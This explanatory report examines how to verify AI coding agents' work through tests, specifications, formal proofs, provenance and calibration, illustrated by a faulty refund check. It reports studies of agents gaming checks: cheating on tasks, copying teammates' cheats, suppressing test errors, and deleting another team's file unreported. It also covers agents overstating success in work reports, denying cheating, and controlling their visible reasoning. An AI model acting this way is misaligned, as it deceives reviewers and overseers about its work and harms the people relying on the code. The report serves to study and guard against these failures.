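An agent may also pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, traces it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes. If a training task has a loophole, the model may learn to use it because that also earns the reward.

In coding work, this can happen without any tampering. *Why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, includes a test environment in which an agent must make a chart draw in under 150 milliseconds while still looking right. The agent can run a script that checks both requirements, but the automatic checks on the pull request cover neither. The agent cheats if it misses a requirement and still marks the pull request as ready for review. A busy reviewer would see passing checks and a claim that the work was done.

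In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents do such things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range. These are some of the results:

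| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

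Differences between neighbouring models in the table deserve little weight. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also differ widely, so a developer's good experience with one model is a poor guide to the next, even from the same company. Even at a rate of 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent runs is 55%. That would apply to a team's own work only if its tasks were as likely to prompt cheating as Gray Swan's, and most are probably less so.

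Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. The models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions made cheating more common.

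These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary programming, where looking up a published solution is often good practice. Reading the answer from the test system is closer to a problem that ordinary programming does have, writing code that returns whatever the tests expect. An agent that does this may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

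Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, which seriously undermines their independence. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in which teammates could see one another's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed and 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

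The outputs of eight such agents are far from independent, so agreement among them adds little evidence that any of them is right. Rejecting a bad patch isn't enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid kept the cheat the same and varied its label, so the difference between accepted and rejected cheats is good causal evidence of the label's effect. How often real teams of agents share their work this openly is a separate question.

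### Success varies with the kind of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports the figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

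The kind of work affected success even more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The lower figure is probably more relevant to the shop's refund feature, because customers also depend on that code directly, although a refund check is a far smaller job.

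The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The improvement could come from better models, but it could also come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. In another article on OpenAI's research, The Rundown AI notes that the company's success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the chart shows a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

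The Python project that Leith studied shows similar unevenness on a smaller scale. The AI's statements to its user were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. Because a response usually contains several statements, about one response in four or five had at least one error. Users are most likely to build on the proposals, which were the least accurate statements.

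Benchmarks may overstate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with the length that benchmark results would predict, and finds the prediction 33 times too long. For Google, it is 41 times too long. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores from one index into METR's time horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. Researchers may also give agents unusually messy tasks. Still, these factors are unlikely to fully explain a 33-fold gap, which is consistent with how agents perform when a task has no clear test to aim at. METR also has concerns about measurement, though it sees rapid progress. In the second half of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add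 that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Defects after merging

A team deciding how far to rely on an agent would most like to know how often its merged changes turn out to be faulty, and whether human-written changes do better. Good figures are hard to get because researchers have to know who wrote each change, wait for its bugs to surface, and link each bug to the change that caused it. The standard method, SZZ, finds the change that last touched the lines altered by a bug fix. As Leith notes, it can identify the wrong change, for example one that only reformatted those lines. It also finds nothing until someone fixes the bug, so the change containing the refund error would count as a success until the shop noticed the missing 20.

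Comparing agents with people is harder still, because they get different work. Suppose both introduce defects in 2% of page-layout changes and 10% of payment changes. If the agent does 90 layout changes and 10 payment changes, and the people do the reverse, the agent's overall defect rate is 2.8% and the people's is 9.2%. The agent looks more than three times as reliable, even though both are equally reliable on each type of change. A fair human baseline has to come from similar changes in similar projects.

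Existing research only partly meets this standard. According to Leith, earlier studies of code repositories compared AI-written and human-written commits by code metrics, security flaws and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). These measures are useful warning signs, but none shows how often the code failed in use. Leith's own project has no human baseline because people wrote none of it. AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents, is large enough for careful comparisons, but it ends in August 2025, so it covers older models than developers use now.

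*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found bugs to be widespread. The studies most often reported functional bugs and stability bugs (roughly, wrong results and crashes). These findings span many models and test conditions, and can't be turned into a defect rate for merged code.

Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that gives some idea of which defects are likely to survive testing and review. Respondents found syntax errors the easiest to diagnose and fix. They had more trouble with misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which resemble mistakes that human developers make. Tests and reviewers tend to remove the easy errors first, so the harder ones should make up a larger share of the defects that reach customers. A second refund on the same order is an example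 of an omitted edge case, and a team's list of its past bugs is probably a good place to look for others.

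## Verifying code with tests, specifications and proofs

Verifiability is how easily someone other than the producer can check a result. A sorted list is easy to check because anyone can read through it and see whether the items are in order. The shop's partial refunds are harder to check because the checker must first know which refunds the shop wants to allow, and the manager didn't specify that in the request.

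Verification means checking that the code does what its specification requires. A specification states what a program must do, in ordinary or formal language. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people actually need. Burns and colleagues describe this as the difference between building the system right and building the right system, and they expect engineers to spend more of their effort on validation as code becomes easier to produce. If the shop's written rule is that no refund may exceed the price of the order, the agent's code passes verification and the mistake is a failure of validation.

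### Five kinds of check

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | An input and the expected result | The code is right on that input | Every other input |
| Property-based test | A general rule and a description of valid inputs | The rule held on every input the tool tried | Untried inputs, and anything the rule omits |
| Static analysis | The code and a list of known error types | The tool found none of those errors | Errors in the program's logic |
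| Inferred specification | The request, the code and its comments | The code agrees with a machine's guess at its purpose | Whether the guess is right |
| Machine-checked proof | The code, a formal specification and a model of the machine | The code meets the specification on every input the model covers | Whether the specification and the model are right |

Example tests tend to be missing where the bugs are. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who didn't think to test a case probably didn't handle it in the code either.

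In property-based testing, the engineer states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it, so no one has to think of each case. For the shop, the rule could be that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. If the tool picks two refunds at random between 0 and 100 on an order of 100, their total exceeds 100 half the time, so the test would expose the defect almost at once. The test would miss the defect if the engineer had limited it to one refund per order.

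The rule itself can also be too weak. Maaz and colleagues illustrate the method with a test that a sorting function returns numbers in ascending order, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller rule, which also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. An example test that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 would catch the empty list too, so a few examples are worth keeping alongside a general rule.

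Agents can propose such rules themselves. Maaz and colleagues had an agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages, infer rules and test them, which produced 984 bug reports. Of the 50 reports they reviewed by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs that were worth reporting. Of the reports that a model scored highest, 86% were valid. For instance, the agent found that a NumPy function that should return only positive numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

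It also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes gave a day that wasn't a Sunday. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendars. It took their explanation to show why even a rule as seemingly safe as "Easter falls on a Sunday" did not apply.

Static analysis needs no specification from the user because it can check expectations that apply to nearly all software, such as that programs shouldn't crash, hang or read memory not allocated to them. Brun and colleagues call these implicit specifications. The refund defect violates none of them, since the program compares two valid numbers and pays out a valid amount. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of defect a logic bug. Logic bugs break unwritten rules about how the software should work and rarely trigger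 failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

### Guessing the specification, or asking for it

Most code has no full written specification, so several research tools try to reconstruct one. SpecRover reads a project's code and a bug report, infers what the code should do, and uses this to guide a fix, which a second AI model reviews. Brun and colleagues report that this inference makes the fixes significantly more accurate, even when they are not formally proved correct. Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest using inferred specifications to check tests as well, since an agent that writes a test also has to guess the expected result.

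A specification inferred from code can contain the same error it is supposed to expose. From the shop's faulty code, a tool would probably infer that a refund must not exceed the price, which the code already satisfies. The tool would not find a better rule in the manager's one-line request either.

Asking a person avoids this problem. TiCoder, another research tool, shows the user an input and a possible output and asks whether that behaviour is acceptable. It might ask the manager, "This order cost 100 and we have refunded 60. Should we pay another 60?" The manager could answer in seconds without reading any code. However, the tool must first generate a case with a second refund, and Brun and colleagues warn that too many questions defeat the purpose of automation. They cite gains of 30% to 50% in code accuracy or bug detection from such interactive methods, but add that many of the tools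 have been tested only on small examples or in narrow domains, so gains may be smaller in a large company's codebase.

### A specification for refunds

Let *P* be what the customer paid, *R* the total already refunded on the order, and *r* the new claim. The agent's code enforces this rule:

*r* ≤ *P*

A proof that every refund obeys this rule would succeed, because the code checks it before paying. Yet 60 ≤ 100 is true both times, and the shop pays 120. With *n* refunds, the rule allows a total of up to *n* times the price. The shop needs a different rule:

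*R* + *r* ≤ *P*

The total starts at zero. Each payment raises it from *R* to *R* + *r*, and the rule allows the payment only if *R* + *r* is at most *P*. The total can therefore never exceed the price, however many refunds there are. The second claim now fails, because 60 + 60 is more than 100.

This rule also has gaps, because a program that refuses every refund satisfies it. Paying a claim of −50 satisfies it too, but would lower the recorded total and allow an overpayment later. A better specification requires the program to pay *r* if and only if *r* > 0 and *R* + *r* ≤ *P*, and to raise *R* by exactly *r* with each payment.

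Even a valid proof that the program meets that specification may not protect the shop. Suppose two employees each enter a refund of 60 at the same moment. Both copies of the program read *R* = 0, find that 60 is within the limit, and pay the refund. If the proof relies on the assumption that one refund finishes before the next begins, it is still valid, but the assumption is false in this case. Somebody at the shop also has to decide whether *P* should include the postage, because no proof can settle that.

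### From a request to a proof

Brun and colleagues propose automating the whole route from a request to proven code. Their roadmap has three parts:

1. A tool questions the user and turns the answers, along with examples and counterexamples, into a formal specification.
2. A tool writes code to meet that specification, ideally in a language designed for verification. In Dafny, for example, a programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs.
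3. A tool writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects it.

Work on one part can also lead to changes in another. A failed proof may turn up a counterexample, such as two refunds of 60 on an order of 100, and someone then has to work out whether the code or the specification is wrong.

Brun and colleagues thought this could happen within five to ten years. Agents now write enormous proofs, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has moved the bottleneck to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, specialises in this sort of work and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the refund example supports them, because its proof is trivial and all the difficulty lies in finding the right rule.

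Burns and colleagues use the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user envisions and what a model generates. They want tools that prompt users about unstated assumptions, record how and why each request turned into a specification, and keep comparing the specification with the code and tests. Such a record could be very useful to a reviewer because it would show that the rule *r* ≤ *P* came from the agent and that the manager never saw it. However, these are proposals for research, and the workshop report doesn't include a trial of them.

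For some jobs, people can reuse one specification many times. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* makes this case for tasks such as translating programs between programming languages. A translation has to behave like the original, so one definition of "behaves like" can serve for any number of programs, and the human effort stays constant as the work grows. This doesn't help with new features like partial refunds, which have no original to match. A faithful translation would also preserve the original's errors, so the shop's program would still pay out 120.

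### What AI-written proofs have covered

Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a formal specification, used to be too expensive for almost all software. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

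In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much easier formal verification had become. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. The researchers restated the expected outcome of existing fuzz tests as a formal property. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them with its kernel, a small program that decides whether a proof is valid.

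EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs each exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of those inputs. The proofs assume that each program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries being tested. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a longer list.

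The attempt to prove that programs don't crash also found bugs that made some of them crash. Fuzzing had missed hundreds of bugs, including a memory overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude wrote fixes for these bugs. Where it had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired version, which users don't have until they update.

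The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic credits 15 people. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a month, the total would be a little over one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the seL4 proof covers what the system is supposed to do, whereas these proofs mostly show that the code doesn't crash. It also leaves out the cost of computing and of any tools the two companies had already built. But even if the effort saved per program is much smaller than these figures suggest, one project covered 123 libraries, which would have been impractical at seL4's rate.

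A no-crash proof would not stop the shop from paying out 120, since that isn't a crash. But AI systems have also proved properties beyond the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security guarantees for the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. One of them is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

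The zlib and Signal projects both started from a precise public description of what the software should do, but few companies have a comparable description of their refund rules.

### Can a proof replace reading the code?

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, links the new interest in proofs to AI coding. Agents leave a hole in people's understanding of the programs they write, so teams need some other source of assurance. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. For this to work in general, five things have to be true:

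1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The proof is about the code that will actually run.
3. Everything outside the proof behaves as the proof assumes.
4. The specification covers everything that matters.
5. People read code only to find out whether it is correct.

Kleppmann's point about the checker is sound. It doesn't matter how much nonsense a model writes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Checkers are small, and a user who doubts one can run several. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accept the 17.4-million-line proof. A checker can still have a bug, and Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) says that people discussing new proofs now consider whether a language model has found and exploited one.

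Whether a proof applies to the real code depends on the method. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude restate a software kit in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and got 16 pull requests with fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a proof holds only for the restated version, so it can miss bugs in details the restatement leaves out.

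Proving properties of the compiled program avoids this problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a program on x86, a common type of processor, and notes that it removes the need to trust the compiler. The approach could expose Thompson's back door. If a compiled login program accepts a secret password, an attempt to prove that it accepts only registered passwords would fail, even if the source code looks innocent. But a proof that the program never crashes would succeed with the back door in place.

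A proof about a program assumes that everything outside the proof behaves correctly, and this assumption has already failed in practice. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. The kirancodes.me article *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent, which was not told about the proofs, attacked the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file that declared an absurdly large data size could crash the program, because nobody had verified the code that reads archive files.

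The premise about the specification is the weakest. A machine can misstate even a mathematician's theorem, which is far more precise than most business rules. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The checker correctly accepted them because they were valid proofs of other statements. A specification can also be incomplete. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the lean-zip theorem, so that theorem alone doesn't show that the program makes anything smaller.

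Keles argues that verification used to take so much work, and a researcher's reputation depended on it so heavily, that nobody spent years proving something trivial. Other experts also reviewed projects like seL4 and built on them, and still found bugs. Proofs now appear far too quickly for these safeguards to work. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". Some software, such as a user interface, has no single definition of correct behaviour.

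People also read code for reasons other than correctness, such as checking whether it is needlessly complicated or learning how it works before changing it, and a proof doesn't help with either of these.

A proof can spare people much of the reading for the properties it covers, but they still have to read the specification and the assumptions. Kleppmann also expects the challenge to move there. What remains to be read may be only a couple of lines, as in the refund example. In the Signal project, nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Reading those at 200 lines an hour would take one person more than three weeks, although other projects could reuse the processor model. Brun and colleagues note that a complete formal specification is often longer than the program, and in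 those cases it might be quicker to read the code.

### What makes a check independent

A check is much less useful if it shares a mistake with the code. Suppose an agent overlooks some condition in one change out of ten, and whoever writes the tests also overlooks one in ten. If the oversights are unrelated, both happen in only one change out of 100. If the same agent writes the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, as with the refund change, both can happen in one out of ten. The agent's tests would still catch slips, such as a misplaced minus sign.

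Burns and colleagues warn that agents can write large test suites that confirm wrong behaviour while scoring well on coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. For example, the shop's single test, a refund of 60, runs the line with the faulty check, so that line counts as covered. Brun and colleagues describe CodeT, a research system that generates both programs and tests and picks programs that agree with the tests. This filters out careless errors, but where the model has misunderstood the task, CodeT may favour programs that reflect the same misunderstanding.

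Burns and colleagues recommend writing code with one model and using different models to attack and test it. This should help catch errors that a particular model tends to miss. It would probably help the shop less, because a second model that gets the same one-line request lacks the same information. The tester needs another source for what the program should do, such as the manager, the accounting rules or a list of past bugs. It is also better to write the tests before seeing the code, since a tester who has read reasonable-looking code tends to take the expected results from it.

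The agent that writes the code shouldn't have final approval of the check either. In one run, Maaz and colleagues' agent wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors, so the test passed. It noticed this when reviewing its own work, removed the wrapper and found a real bug. An agent that cheats might leave the wrapper in, or weaken a specification until the proof succeeds. To guard against weakened specifications, Google DeepMind's system has a person guide the writing of the specification and then accepts only proofs of the approved version.

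A team can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. The shop's engineers could put the old faulty check back into a correct version of the refund code and try the proof again. The proof fails if the specification is *R* + *r* ≤ *P* but still succeeds if it is *r* ≤ *P*, so the second specification is too weak to catch the error.

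## Transparency about the work done and its uncertainty

The word "transparency" covers four kinds of information that an engineer can't get by checking the finished code.

| Kind | What it offers in the refund example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The commands, edits and test results, including the one test with a single refund | It may be too long to read, and a passing test in it may be a weak test |
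| Provenance | The refund rule came from the agent, not from the manager | People may treat the origin of code as a sign of its quality |
| Explanation | A reason for comparing the claim with the price | It can sound right and be false |
| Statement of uncertainty | A warning about repeat refunds, or a figure such as "90% sure" | The figure may be too high, or the same for good and bad changes |

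The software that runs an agent can automatically record the agent's actions and the origin of its code. Explanations and statements of uncertainty usually come from the model that wrote the code, so they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, the shop's agent might wrongly explain that its check stops customers from getting back more than they paid, describing what the check should do rather than what it does.

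### Tracing code back to a request

Aleti and colleagues use "traceability" for the ability to link an output to the inputs, models and processes behind it. For a code change, the links form a chain. If the shop had kept one, it might have looked like this:

1. Requirement: the manager's request for partial refunds, with a reference number.
2. Instruction: the exact words the agent received, the reference number, and the model's name and version.
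3. Edits: each changed block of code, the session that produced it, and any rule the agent added by itself.
4. Tests: each test, its result, the requirement it checks, and the version of the code it ran on.
5. Merge: the version that entered the codebase and the person who approved it.

When the shop notices the missing 20, an engineer can start at the faulty line and follow the links backwards. They lead to an edit and then to an instruction that contains no rule about the price, so the agent must have added the rule itself. A reviewer could also have followed the links forwards before the merge and found that only one test checks the requirement, and that it uses a single refund. The trace doesn't flag either problem, so someone has to follow the links to find them.

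Leith traced each block of code in the AI-written Python tool back to the commit and the trigger that produced it. A full trace also needs the record of each session, because the AI fixed many of its errors before committing anything.

It is easy to overlook which version of the code a test was run on. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished code-repair program produced the required reports in both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version the agent had run. Jarmak addresses this by tying each verdict to the version of the code, the version of the checker and the environment of the run. Jarmak also keeps the original record unaltered and builds summaries from it, since nobody can recover details lost in a rewrite.

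When people and agents work on the same lines, it becomes hard to tell who wrote what. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, point out that a person may revise generated code before submitting it, and that reviewers rarely see exactly where each line came from. A single "AI-made" label on the pull request records neither the origin of each line nor the purpose of the code. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent. A trace that includes the instruction and the agent's added rules would save some of that work.

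### Reports that don't match the record

After a long task, developers often rely on the agent's report of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real working sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported, so an unfaithful claim could still be true. For example, an agent that writes "refunds now work" after testing one refund has claimed too much, even if refunds do work.

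In one case, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit and explained it fluently, but the problem was discovered only because the user ran the program.

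Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In about 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for example by announcing that a feature worked without enough evidence in the record. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The sample includes only claims that users caught, so claims that are hard to catch are probably more common than it suggests.

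Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. With so few reports, a true error rate as high as 13% could still produce no contradictions by chance. But the pattern fits Yang and colleagues' concern that training may reward answers that sound complete because faithful reporting is harder to measure.

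Software can check an agent's report against the record of its session. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and look for evidence in the session. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, while the same model scored about 80% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Both methods need the full record, so a team that keeps only the summaries can't use either. In Jarmak's design, an agent's report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark it as complete.

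### Explanations and visible reasoning

An explanation can describe the code correctly and still be wrong about how the agent arrived at it. Suppose an engineer asks why the code limits refunds to the price, and the agent answers that this follows the shop's refund policy. If the record of actions shows that the agent never opened a policy document, the answer is a guess made afterwards. An engineer who believes it may leave the rule unchanged for years.

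Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This may be a better source because it comes before the change, but it is becoming a less complete record, according to findings that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI published in late 2026. The institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves. Visible reasoning is still worth searching, because a line such as "assume one refund per order" would lead an engineer straight to the shop's defect. The absence of such a line is only weak evidence that the agent made no such assumption.

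Explanations also affect people whether or not they are accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI recommendation to accept or reject each one. Some recommendations came alone, some with review comments, and some with both comments and explanations beside the relevant lines. Participants reported the most trust when they saw both comments and explanations (3.99 out of 5), but they agreed with the AI most often (89% of the time) when they saw comments without explanations. The detailed explanations may have prompted more questions.

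These figures don't show whether explanations led to better decisions, because agreeing with a recommendation is only good when the recommendation is right. The system also wrote the detailed explanations in a separate step after making its recommendation, and nothing guaranteed that they reflected how it had decided. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites experiments with other AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

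### Telling people that code is AI-made

A provenance label is easy to add, and it made people more careful in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The 28 participants, mostly students, had to find and fix errors in three Java programs written by GitHub Copilot. The half who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the twelve bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. They also reported more effort and spent 28% less time reading the task description, which is worrying because such documents often contain requirements. With 14 people in each group, the difference in bugs fixed only just reached statistical significance.

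A much larger experiment found no such benefit. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was complex, and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did, and participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

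Another experiment, reported in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), tested whether labels bias people's choice between patches. Participants saw four real security flaws with two patches for each. AI models had written all eight patches, and the researchers had checked that every one worked. After participants chose a patch, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Participants switched 17.2% of the time when their first choice was labelled as AI-written and 6.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written.

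That difference came entirely from the 79 students. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but this sample is too small to rule out a bias among professionals in general. The statistical test also treated each person's four decisions as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Still, the students clearly reacted to the label, because nothing else about the patches had changed.

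Rahman and colleagues call the evidence on labels mixed, and differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes per program and code that was certain to contain bugs, so extra suspicion could only help. A reviewer deciding on one suggestion has less opportunity to follow up suspicion with a useful check. Suspicion can also lead people to reject good code, as it may have done with the security patches.

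Labels will probably also become less useful as AI writes more of the code. In the JetBrains survey, developers attributed nearly half of their code to agents alone and much of the rest to themselves with AI help. A label that appears on most changes can't tell a reviewer which ones need attention. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a warning about complex code would be more useful. (Labels may still be needed for other reasons, such as rules that require disclosure.)

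### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the changes it rates at 90%, nine in ten should be correct. The Brier score measures how far an agent's statements are from what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of changes, *pᵢ* is the stated probability that change *i* is right, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

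Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence that each of 100 changes is correct, and 70 are. Each correct change adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each incorrect one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, so the score, which is the average per change, is 0.25. If the agent had reported 70% each time, the total would be 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49 = 21 and the score would be 0.21.

In general, if the true chance of being right is *q* and the agent states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The choice of *p* affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that a score that is lowest when a model reports its true belief gives the model no reason to exaggerate.

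Saying 70% every time is still not much use, because it doesn't help anyone decide which changes to check. Suppose a third agent also gets 70 of 100 changes right, but gives 90% confidence for 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. A reviewer who reads only the 40 low-confidence changes will see 24 of the 30 wrong changes.

| Statements on 100 changes, 70 of them right | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
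|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

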